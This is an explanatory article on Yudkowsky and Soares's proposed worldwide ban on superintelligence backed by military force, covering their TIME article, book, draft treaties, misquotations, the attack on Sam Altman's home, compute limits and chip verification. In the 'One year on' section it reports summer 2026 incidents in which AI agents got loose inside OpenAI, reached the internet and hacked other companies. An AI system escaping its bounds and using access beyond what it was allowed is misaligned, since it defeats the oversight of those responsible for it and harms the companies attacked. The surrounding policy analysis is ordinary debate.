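# Yudkowsky and Soares's call for an AI treaty enforced by military force

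## What Yudkowsky and Soares propose, and why they include force

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are American researchers who write about the dangers of AI. They want governments to agree on a worldwide ban on building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at all mental tasks. They also want participating governments to be ready, as a last resort, to destroy the computers of anyone who tries to build it. Yudkowsky argued for this in TIME magazine in March 2023. He and Soares made the case again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and published a draft treaty online with it.

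Yudkowsky and Soares both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky co-founded it, and Soares, who left Google to join in 2014, is now its president, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. From 2000 until about 2022, the institute worked mainly on the technical problem of building smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe, and it has since turned to warning of the danger, as MIRI (2025) told donors. The ban is therefore a fallback, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options.

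The proposal regulates AI through its hardware. Developers train and run AI on specialised processors called AI chips, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells. A leading model needs thousands of them, which companies keep together in datacenters, buildings with the power and cooling to run them. The chips are expensive and come from few suppliers, so governments could plausibly count them, which they could not do with ideas.

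### From extinction to enforcement

The case for force is a chain of five claims:

1. ASI built with present methods would kill everyone.
2. It would do so wherever on Earth somebody built it.
3. A ban therefore has to cover every country.
4. Some countries may refuse to join, so the ban has to bind them as well.
5. A government that rejects the ban has no reason to obey it unless the others can make it stop, so force has to stand behind the ban.

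Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends mostly on their claim about extinction. The claim is narrower than their book's title suggests, since it concerns ASI made with "anything remotely like current techniques", a phrase that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes from the book. In their account, engineers don't write a modern AI's behaviour line by line. An automated process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read a goal off those numbers or write one in. They conclude that a system trained this way will probably end up with goals its makers didn't intend, and that if it is also much more capable than its makers, they won't be able to correct it afterwards or try again.

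The wording varies on how certain this outcome is. In TIME, Yudkowsky called the death of everyone the "most likely result". *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), calls extinction the "expected outcome". The book's title has no such qualifier.

Reviewers criticized this part of the argument. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats the matter as open. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) found the book's evidence for the claim in its title lacking. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains of "premises that aren't fully explained". The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* holds that the only question that matters about the book is whether its central claim is correct. The draft treaty leaves that question open because it defines ASI by capability, as AI able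 to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The book has to prove that such a system would do so.

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once AI outperforms humans at every task. They argue that even a 10 percent chance would justify a halt, because regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere take strict measures against dangers hundreds of times less likely.

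That seems right as an argument for a ban, but it isn't enough to justify bombing a nuclear power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike on a datacenter carries a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. Counting only people now alive, the strike would kill an expected 2.5 percent of the world's population. Someone certain that the datacenter would otherwise produce an ASI that kills everyone should accept that risk. Someone who gives ASI a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and this particular site a 10 percent chance of producing it, expects the strike to save only 1 percent and should refuse. So a person can agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that ASI is intolerably dangerous and support the treaty, but still object to its last clause.

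The step from a danger "anywhere" to a ban "everywhere" is less contentious, at least among people who accept the danger, because a partial ban would mostly change who builds ASI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. It is unclear how far any of these developers would then be from ASI.

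Yudkowsky concedes that it is unusual to bind states that refuse to sign. In notes he added to the TIME text on March 31, 2023, he accepted his critics' point that most international agreements, including the one on nuclear non-proliferation, bind only the countries that sign. He acknowledged that it would be "extraordinary" for an alliance to announce that it would strike an outsider, but he preferred this to a plan that needed every country's consent, which he thought would be impossible. As a precedent he offered Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, Iraq's unfinished nuclear reactor. The precedent isn't a close fit, because Israel, the attacker, was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Iraq, the target, was a member.

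### The TIME article, measure by measure

In March 2023 an open letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this was better than nothing but didn't sign it. He wrote in TIME that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. The field had taken more than sixty years to get from its first ideas to GPT-4, he argued, and making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long, or about thirty years. He called instead for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs.

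Yudkowsky also wanted governments to shut down all existing large GPU clusters, where companies refine the most powerful systems, and all large training runs. They would then cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the cap over the years as training methods improve. If a better algorithm produces the same ability with half the computation, an unchanged cap would permit a model that previously needed twice the limit. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the cap in 2023, but the later drafts do.

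Yudkowsky allowed no exception for governments or militaries. If the policy began in the United States, China would have to see that the Americans were giving up a dangerous technology rather than keeping it for themselves, and it would not believe this if a military laboratory were exempt. The only exception he considered was for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and stopped before it could talk or plan. He would drop even this if it complicated the negotiations.

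To keep the banned work from moving abroad, governments would make immediate multinational agreements and track every GPU sold. In the sentence for which the article is best remembered, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence indicates that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A rogue datacenter here means a site with many AI chips that operates outside the agreed monitoring. Governments could strike once such a country was building a cluster, without proof that anyone had begun a forbidden training run or that a superintelligence was near.

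In the next paragraph Yudkowsky asked governments to say openly in their diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI is a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He wrote that allied nuclear countries should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. Critics read this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky rejected that reading and said he meant the risk that the country under attack would retaliate.

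In notes he added over the following days, Yudkowsky gave two reasons for writing about force even though it was bound to overshadow the rest of the proposal. One was that an advocate should be honest about the harm a policy can do, so that opponents can argue that the treaty isn't worth it. Every law relies on the threat of prison, and an effective treaty may rely on sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people outright.

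The other reason is to avoid a war caused by miscalculation. Suppose the United States, Britain and China come to believe that a Russian datacenter could kill them all. They will attack it even if Russia promises nuclear retaliation, because they expect to die otherwise. If Russia believes its promise will deter them, it will keep building, and the result will be a war that neither side expected. A warning well in advance might prevent that, and Yudkowsky added that it would be needed even if the datacenter were in fact harmless. This is a good argument for governments that already believe in the danger to make their intentions clear, but it gives no reason to believe in the danger.

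He did not expect governments to adopt the plan. "I expect that we all die", he wrote.

### The 2025 book and the drafts that followed

The book keeps the structure of the 2023 proposal and spends longer on what should happen before an attack. It sets a low limit on unmonitored hardware. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published online, notes that the book's clearly safe limit is half the draft's, or about eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

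In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a state that stays outside the ban and starts an unmonitored datacenter. They argue that the other powers should tell it that the project frightens them, ask it to stop, and offer it a place in the treaty on equal terms. Those powers should make clear that they will otherwise destroy the site by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrike, and should hold to this even if the state threatens a nuclear response. The magazine article had also called for accepting a nuclear risk.

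In the online supplement's entry *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares first argue that force would rarely be necessary. They say a leader who understood the danger would want the treaty for the same reason that no leader starts a nuclear war. They worry more about a government that sees a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and finds those odds attractive. Such a government would still face a coalition that might include the United States, China and Russia. If it went ahead anyway, they write, "the use of military force by signatory nations may be required".

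The supplement cites the American strike on Iran of June 2025, which aimed to disrupt Iran's ability to make nuclear weapons, as a precedent. The strike shows that a government will bomb facilities to stop a technology it fears. It is weaker support for a treaty regime, because the United States acted on its own judgement, without authorisation from a treaty body.

The draft treaty puts these ideas into legal clauses, though its drafters caution that they are not policymakers and know little international law. Scher and colleagues published MIRI's longer version in November 2025. The four texts differ most in what would trigger an attack and what must happen before one.

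| Text | Who acts | Against whom | On what trigger | After which earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME article, March 2023 | Countries allied in the moratorium | A country outside the agreement | Intelligence that it is building a GPU cluster | No sequence of steps, though the allies state their position openly beforehand |
| The book, September 2025 | The powers that support the ban | A state outside the ban | It keeps building an unmonitored datacenter | A request to stop, an offer to join, a warning |
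| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty*, online | Any member state | Any state or other actor, member or not | Credible evidence that it is pursuing ASI in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to | Sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | A coalition under the United States and China | Developers that threaten the halt | ASI development that milder pressure fails to stop | Export controls on chips, sanctions, visa bans |

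The draft treaty is more cautious than the TIME article because a member needs evidence that somebody is aiming at ASI before using force, but its definitions weaken this requirement. Unauthorised AI development that breaks the treaty's training limits automatically counts as an attempt to build ASI, so the attacker doesn't have to show what the developer intended. The draft also goes further than the article by allowing attacks on members as well as outsiders. Scher and colleagues use the mildest wording. Their overview of the agreement ends with "Disrupt ASI development if needed", which could cover anything from a computer virus to a bombing raid.

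### One year on

Yudkowsky and Soares had not softened their position by the book's first anniversary. In June 2026 MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) still described the institute's work as making the case for a global halt, and reported an opinion piece that asked the US government to lead it. On September 16, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed the book's reception and what AI had done since. They noted that Representative Brad Sherman had held the book up in Congress in January. They gave more space to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents got loose inside OpenAI, reached the internet and by July were hacking other companies. They appealed to readers for "all hands on deck".

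Those incidents are evidence that current training doesn't reliably produce systems that stay within bounds, which is one step in the argument, but they are much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Gioino reports that the incidents encouraged Soares because they exposed the public to part of the case without, as far as anyone knows, doing lasting harm.

In the same October 2026 article, Soares again discussed force, comparing action against a rogue superintelligence project to American strikes on Iranian uranium enrichment sites. He said he could imagine favouring "air strikes on Canadian data centers" if Canada were trying to build an ASI and had a real chance of succeeding. Canada is an ally of the United States, and he presumably chose it because he thinks an ASI would be dangerous whoever owned it. He described such a strike as "just how a nation treats a serious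 problem". Under the drafts, a nation would try sanctions or the Security Council before striking, if there was time.

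## The airstrike controversy: checking what was said

Since 2023, people have retold Yudkowsky's sentence about a rogue datacenter in many forms, some of them fair and some invented. A reader can check any of them with four questions. For the TIME article itself, the answers are:

1. Who uses the force? Governments that belong to the moratorium.
2. Against which target? A cluster of AI chips in a country outside the agreement.
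3. With which weapon? An airstrike. Yudkowsky didn't write "conventional", though that is what people normally understand by the word.
4. Under what condition? The moratorium exists, and intelligence indicates that the country is building the cluster.

### "Bombing datacenters"

Several publications used some form of this phrase. Solana wrote of a "suggestion we start bombing data centers" in his newsletter piece *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*. The technology site Futurism put "bomb datacenters" in its article's web address and wrote that Yudkowsky wanted AI shut down "by any means necessary". Those are not his words, though the article quoted the TIME sentence correctly further down. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics was more careful, putting the real quotation in its headline and reporting his view as "we should be prepared to blow up rogue data centers".

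In his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky called the phrase a fabricated quotation, "two words I did not utter", and accused the people who use it of lying.

His denial is accurate for the TIME article and the notes he added to it in 2023, since neither contains the phrase. His other statements are harder to check, because he tweets a lot and has talked for hours on podcasts. He came close in the notes, where he wrote that allied countries should "be willing to airstrike a GPU farm built by a non-signatory country", which most people would call bombing a datacenter.

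The phrase is a misquotation. As a paraphrase, it gets the kind of target right and the weapon roughly right, but leaves out who would attack and under what condition. Yudkowsky says some of the people he corrected replied that he had "pretty much said that" and that the difference wasn't important. It isn't important to critics who think no government should bomb another country over its computers, because they will object to the full sentence just as much.

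The omission matters more to a reader who wants to know whether Yudkowsky is encouraging attacks on datacenters that exist today. "Bombing datacenters" could describe a man with a truck bomb, which is the misreading he complains of. In the TIME plan, governments would close existing clusters by law and reserve airstrikes for a country that built one despite the ban. A short summary can fairly use the word "bomb" if it says that he wants allied governments to be ready to bomb a datacenter that violates a worldwide ban.

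### Nuclear strikes and nuclear war

The claim that Yudkowsky called for "nuking datacenters" is false. He wrote of an airstrike, and the nuclear danger he meant was that the country under attack might retaliate. In his 2023 notes he added that the taboo against using nuclear weapons before an opponent does "continues to make sense to me".

His position was the same three years later. In the 2026 essay he wrote that there is "absolutely no reason to nuke a noncompliant datacenter", since a conventional missile would be enough. He also called the nuclear taboo one of the great triumphs since the Second World War.

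Vice made a different claim in its 2023 headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. This is close to Yudkowsky's view of which outcome is worse. He did put preventing extinction by AI ahead of preventing a nuclear exchange, and he would presumably prefer a war with survivors to an event with none. But Vice replaced "AI extinction scenarios" with "developing advanced AI", and the two are equivalent only to someone who already agrees that advanced AI leads to extinction. Other readers will conclude that he would sacrifice billions of people to stop a useful technology.

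The article under the headline is less accurate. Vice wrote that Yudkowsky wants the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". He proposed no nuclear threat, and the airstrikes he proposed were a response to building a GPU cluster, which is much narrower than research. Vice also wrote that he thinks the great powers "should not stop short of a full nuclear exchange", which turns a risk he would accept into something he recommends. It also reported his ceiling on computing power as a ceiling on "power draw", which means electricity use.

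Vice raised a serious concern that the United States or China would go to war over an airstrike on its own soil. Yudkowsky hoped both countries would join the agreement, but if China had stayed out, the rule in his article would have applied to China too.

He also made the nuclear misreading easy by not saying in the article which side would use nuclear weapons first. The article seems less clear than he maintains. He says its meaning is plain to anyone who hasn't already heard a false account of it. On a forum where many people sympathise with him, one commenter accused him of advocating nuclear attacks, then reread the text and withdrew the accusation. Another, who had posted Yudkowsky's clarification there, doubted that the meaning was as obvious as he claimed. TIME had given him one day to write the piece, which may partly explain the lack of clarity.

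### What the TIME article left out

Some critics read the article correctly and still found it alarming. One of their objections was to defenders calling the plan a treaty "with teeth", because treaty members ordinarily punish one another for breaking promises, and a country outside the treaty has made none. A defender replied that a non-signatory that openly flouted the Biological Weapons Convention might also face force. Yudkowsky accepted that such a policy would be extraordinary.

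Yudkowsky also didn't say that anyone should ask the offending country to stop before launching an airstrike. He and Soares added that step in their 2025 book.

In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky seems to remember his TIME article as milder than it was. He says critics objected to his statement that the allies "might have to airstrike a datacenter if diplomacy failed", and he recalls people asking why he had mentioned a "conventional airstrike". The qualifications "if diplomacy failed" and "conventional" both fit what he now proposes, but neither is in the TIME sentence, so critics who faulted the article for lacking them were not misquoting him.

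### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Yudkowsky wrote the 2026 essay after an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, according to the authorities, he went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and state prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, as the Associated Press reported in *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026).

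Moreno-Gama also faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm. Police found him with kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning". The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, says in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that in the document he called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

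The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home was in a mental health crisis, according to his public defender, who called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). At a July 8 hearing, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, and the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19 (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

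Some people blamed Yudkowsky's language. John Alioto, an AI engineer who has worked at Microsoft and Google, argued that the TIME sentence is violent rhetoric that helped cause the attack. He made this argument in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, a debate with Liron Shapira, who rejects it entirely.

The known facts give Alioto little support. The passages that the Associated Press and the U.S. Attorney's Office quoted contain nothing about treaties, airstrikes or Yudkowsky, though Moreno-Gama did write about "our impending extinction", a fear that Yudkowsky has done more than most people to spread. Moreno-Gama had joined the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, about two years earlier. The group counted about 34 messages from him, none containing an explicit call to violence, and had flagged one as "ambiguous".

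More plausibly, talk of extinction in general affected him. That would implicate many people besides Yudkowsky, including hundreds of scientists who have publicly called AI an extinction risk. Altman himself wrote after the attack that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", though he also asked people to tone down their rhetoric.

Yudkowsky argues in the essay that speech about a danger this large can't depend on what a disturbed person might do after hearing it. In his view, the leaders of a movement owe the public a sincere effort to keep their followers peaceful, but can't be expected to succeed every time. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 open letter, both condemned the attack.

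The claim that Yudkowsky calls for violence by individuals is false. In the TIME article, he calls for force by governments. In the days after it appeared, he wrote that he considers laws against new housing wrong but doesn't endorse shooting the city councillor who enforces them. He wrote this three years before the attack, so the distinction wasn't a response to it. In the 2026 essay, he wrote that Altman should have no reason to fear "fire in the night", or violence from anyone except a state enforcing its laws.

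### Whether lawful force is violence

Yudkowsky opens the 2026 essay with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that taxes are collected at gunpoint, because a person who refuses to pay, then refuses the fine, then escapes from jail will be shot. He accepts this, but thinks a well-run state uses force in a way people can predict and avoid. The force comes from a few known sources, and people who pay the tax know that nobody will shoot them. This can be true even when the law is bad. In his example, a peasant who must hand over two-thirds of the harvest and gets little in return at least knows how to stay safe. Yudkowsky argues that when ordinary people say "violence", they mean the kind they can't see coming.

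He wants a ban on superintelligence to work like such a law. Governments would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of datacenters under international supervision, and everybody would know in advance what would happen to anyone who built another. As in 2023, he wants the threat stated plainly. He now cites one historical view of 1939, in which Hitler read Britain's warnings over Poland himself, took their polite phrasing as a sign of weakness, and invaded.

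One reader of the TIME article replied that a police officer who shoots someone may be acting legally, and even rightly, but the victim is still dead. The reader mentioned Breonna Taylor, who had no chance to predict or avoid being killed by American police during a raid on her home. Yudkowsky would agree with much of this, and the two disagree mostly about wording. He limits his claim to states that function well, and he writes that a bullet makes the same hole whoever fires it. The reader also sympathised with his frankness, reasoning that anyone who wants the treaty to work has to support violent enforcement.

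It matters more whether an airstrike on another country would pass Yudkowsky's own test. A government that has been clearly warned can avoid the strike by shutting the site down, but the technicians inside and the people living next door have less choice. A country that never joined the treaty could stay safe only by obeying a rule it had no part in making. One critic imagined Uganda building an AI to cure a disease and foreign governments threatening to bomb it.

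There may also be many possible attackers. Under the online draft treaty, any member state may act on evidence it finds credible, so a country would have to guess how dozens of governments might interpret the same intelligence. The comparison with tax law works much better for a company inside a member state, which would deal with courts and police before facing military force.

A commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but said that states don't always punish predictably and that private force isn't always vigilantism. The commenter argued that the English Parliament's force against Charles I was legitimate because it defended rules the king had broken, and that states often act on whim. The commenter concluded that people with no legal recourse will act against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone, and that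 one shouldn't expect or even hope that all the sane ones will hold back.

### Whether his beliefs imply attacks by individuals

Opponents of AI regulation often charge that if Yudkowsky really thinks AI companies are about to kill everyone, he ought to approve of attacks on them. Some also treat this as a reason to reject the belief. He answers, correctly, that a danger can be real even if somebody could use it to justify a crime.

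His main reply is that such attacks could not stop AI. If Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, tried to close the laboratory, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it no longer needed, because Nvidia sells everything it can make. No single researcher is indispensable, because another would make the same discovery a few months later. Closing 5 percent of AI research would leave everyone "100% dead after slightly more time" rather than save 5 percent of humanity.

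He compares the attacker to a parent who kills puppies because their child has cancer. However certain the parent is of the diagnosis, killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. A commenter objected that this misses how an attacker thinks, because puppies have no connection to cancer, while Altman has some influence on the race to build AI. The objection is fair, and the argument has a small gap, because a person desperate for a delay might want even "slightly more time".

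Yudkowsky's argument therefore also depends on his claim that violence damages the cause. He says that nonviolent movements reach their goals more often, especially in places with functioning police, and that a faction that turns to violence loses the support of the public and politicians. One commenter who had reviewed the research on protests was 80 percent confident that violent protests don't work, but only 40 percent confident that they backfire. Another distrusted the whole literature, arguing that successful movements tend to hide their violent past and that few academics want to publish a paper in favour of violence.

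That evidence is modest, but his argument doesn't require strong evidence. Attacking one executive would cause almost no delay, since the company would appoint another, so even a small loss of public support would outweigh it. But the argument is about results, so it gives no reason to refrain from an attack that would work. Yudkowsky mentions that people on his side may also have moral objections, but he doesn't rely on them because some readers wouldn't find them convincing.

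Moreno-Gama, if he wrote the document, had a different motive. After urging others to kill, he wrote, "I must lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". Yudkowsky thinks this misunderstands what sincere belief requires. In 1945 many people expected that nuclear weapons would spread to every country and that somebody would then use them. They worked for an international agreement to limit the spread. They didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity, because that wouldn't have changed the incentives to build bombs.

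The same reasoning explains how he can favour an airstrike by governments but oppose a truck bomb. A truck bomb would destroy one datacenter while all the others kept running, whereas an airstrike enforcing a working ban would destroy the only datacenter violating it. His case for the strike therefore depends on the ban already being in place, because without it a government that bombed a single datacenter would achieve little more than a truck bomber.

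## Setting up the treaty and finding a breach

### Who has to join

The treaty can't work without the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading AI systems. Scher and colleagues expect these two countries to bring in nearly everyone else. Most states with many AI chips depend on trade with at least one of them, as MIRI points out in a post on countries that stay outside. Only members could run large numbers of AI chips, and poorer members would get technical help and time on the coalition's computers. Countries that stayed out couldn't buy chips from members, might lose the right to sell AI services to them, and could face sanctions.

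The coalition also needs Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI processors, and the Netherlands, where ASML makes the only machines that can print them. Taiwan's disputed status complicates its signing of the treaty. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan already admits nuclear inspectors, under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

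These incentives should work best on countries that want chips and have none, because a country that already owns thousands has less to gain. If it stays out, its companies could undercut rivals that bear the treaty's costs, and MIRI expects such companies to lobby against joining. MIRI also worries that researchers will move to countries outside the treaty, and that the earliest members will carry the heaviest burden, because a small group will have to monitor many outsiders.

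The more basic objection is that the two essential members may not want a treaty. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that neither government was worried enough about ASI to agree to a halt. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025) puts political will first among the things the plan lacks. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper replies that many policies have no support until they suddenly gain it, perhaps after an alarming near miss. Some policies do gain support that way, but that is no reason to expect this one to. MIRI also imagines a gradual approach, in which the two powers first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

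AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) reports that on July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. This is a request from industry for the means to slow down, which is much less than an agreement between governments to stop.

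The states with the strongest armies would enforce the treaty, so one critic of the book undersold it by comparing it to a homeowners' association condemning a war between drug cartels. But those states have to want the treaty, and they are unlikely to if they can't check on one another. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, makes the general point that whether an AI agreement is politically possible can depend on whether states can tell who is complying.

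### Fifteen seats or two

The online draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the member states elect the other ten, spread across the world's regions, for two-year terms. Each seat has one vote and nobody has a veto, so eight votes are enough to order an inspection.

The council in MIRI's paper starts with only the United States and China, though they may add others. It acts by consensus, and either country can veto the decisions of the technical staff. An American and a Chinese inspector must both give written approval on site for any training run large enough to need monitoring.

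Under the online draft, the United States could lose a vote and have to admit inspectors to an American site. A government used to its Security Council veto might never ratify that. Under MIRI's version, the United States and China can each block inspections on their own territory, which is where the other most wants to look. Scher and colleagues try to compensate by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and receive all of the coalition's data unfiltered. If the United States blocked a request, China would still know, and would judge for itself whether the United States was hiding a breach. A treaty with a two-seat council looks easier to sign but worse at resolving suspicions, and every other country would have to obey rules on which it has no vote.

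### The limits, in numbers

Both drafts measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps by a computer. They ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must report the run beforehand, hand over their code and let inspectors see the data. Governments can't recall models that are already public, so people may keep using them, but nobody may train them further ("post-training") with more than 10²³ FLOP.

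These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times what the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a figure below the level they consider dangerous with mid-2025 methods, because nobody knows where the danger starts.

The drafts also require governments to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to a declared site, or declare its current site, within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters chose 16, double the book's limit, partly because a lower number would be harder to police.

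An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision the drafts use. Sixteen of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second, so they need about two years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster of 16,000 needs about 17.5 hours. These times assume the chips run at full theoretical speed, which real training runs don't reach. The drafters' notes on the If Anyone Builds It website also give two years for sixteen chips, based on faster, less precise arithmetic at half of the chips' full speed.

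The table lists these times alongside Scher and colleagues' schedule for finding clusters and the drafters' view of how hard clusters of each size are to find.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Found by | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably easy |
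| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Challenging |

The schedule only works for clusters at the bottom of each size band. Authorities have until day 10 to find a cluster of 1,000, which needs 12 days to break the limit. They also have until day 10 to find a cluster of 9,000, which needs only 31 hours. A cluster of 90 needs 130 days, and authorities might take two years to find it. That two-year target also conflicts with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to declare everything above 16.

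The post-training limit also has a gap. A cluster of exactly 16 H100s is legal and needs no monitoring, yet it could put 10²³ FLOP into an existing public model in about ten weeks. The drafters' notes on the cluster limit give the times for 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for 10²³.

A country has 24 hours to admit inspectors once the council orders an inspection, and a hidden cluster of 12,000 H100s could start and finish a banned run in that time. However, crossing the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP isn't the same as building ASI, and nobody knows how much computation ASI would take. If it took a thousand times the limit, 16,000 chips would need two years and inspectors would have plenty of time. If some new method made ASI possible near the limit, inspectors would arrive after the run had ended.

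### Why the drafts restrict research

Better methods shorten that distance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so a cluster of 16 H100s is only as safe as the drafters intended for the first year. At that rate, about five chips could do the same work after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three. MIRI rates one H100 at three to ten times the power of most home computers.

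Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own. A similar discovery would suddenly reduce the safe cluster size from 16 chips to about two. The head of the treaty's technical staff could immediately lower the legal limits for thirty days, until the council decided, but this would help little if nobody could find clusters of two chips.

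The draft treaties restrict research on better training methods, training across scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips. The treaty's staff would decide which research governments must monitor and which they must ban, and members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. MIRI's paper is narrower than the online draft. It exempts specific applications such as medical diagnosis, and limits medium-sized training runs to techniques from an approved list.

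An American ban might conflict with the First Amendment. The nearest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have tested it.

It would also be hard to know whether other countries were obeying the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and track where they work. Scher still called this a weak point of the plan. A small group might develop new ideas on ordinary computers, without a dedicated facility.

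Tracking researchers also works only while people do the research. If AI systems do it, inspectors have to know what users are asking existing models to do, which Scher considers a much harder problem. The drafts leave this problem for later, on the grounds that the AI of August 2025 was not obviously good enough to speed up the research. The July 2026 letter about "automated AI development" suggests that many people inside the companies no longer think it can wait.

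### How inspectors would follow the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for policing AI hardware. They expect governments could still track new chips and control declared ones even if dangerous clusters become much smaller. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

New chips are the easiest to track because few factories can make them. Scher guesses that about three plants make all the main processors. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and a factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Governments would keep a register of each declared cluster's location and chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update it every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction,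 so that nobody could report chips as scrap and keep them.

At the declared sites, inspectors have to tell banned training from permitted use of existing models. They could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the work an operator reports. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* treats such checks as trustworthy only if they account for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or meet a similarly strict test on outputs. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of these conditions. As a crude but reliable fallback, the drafts require operators to switch off chips if inspectors can't verify what they are doing.

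An article in AI Frontiers argues that governments don't need new technology to find a breach. American and Chinese inspectors could sit inside each other's AI companies and read their messages, code and computing logs, much as the two sides in the Cold War eventually counted each other's warheads by hand. This seems right for known companies, if both governments can accept losing secrets. For hidden projects, the article relies instead on sales records, satellite images and electricity use.

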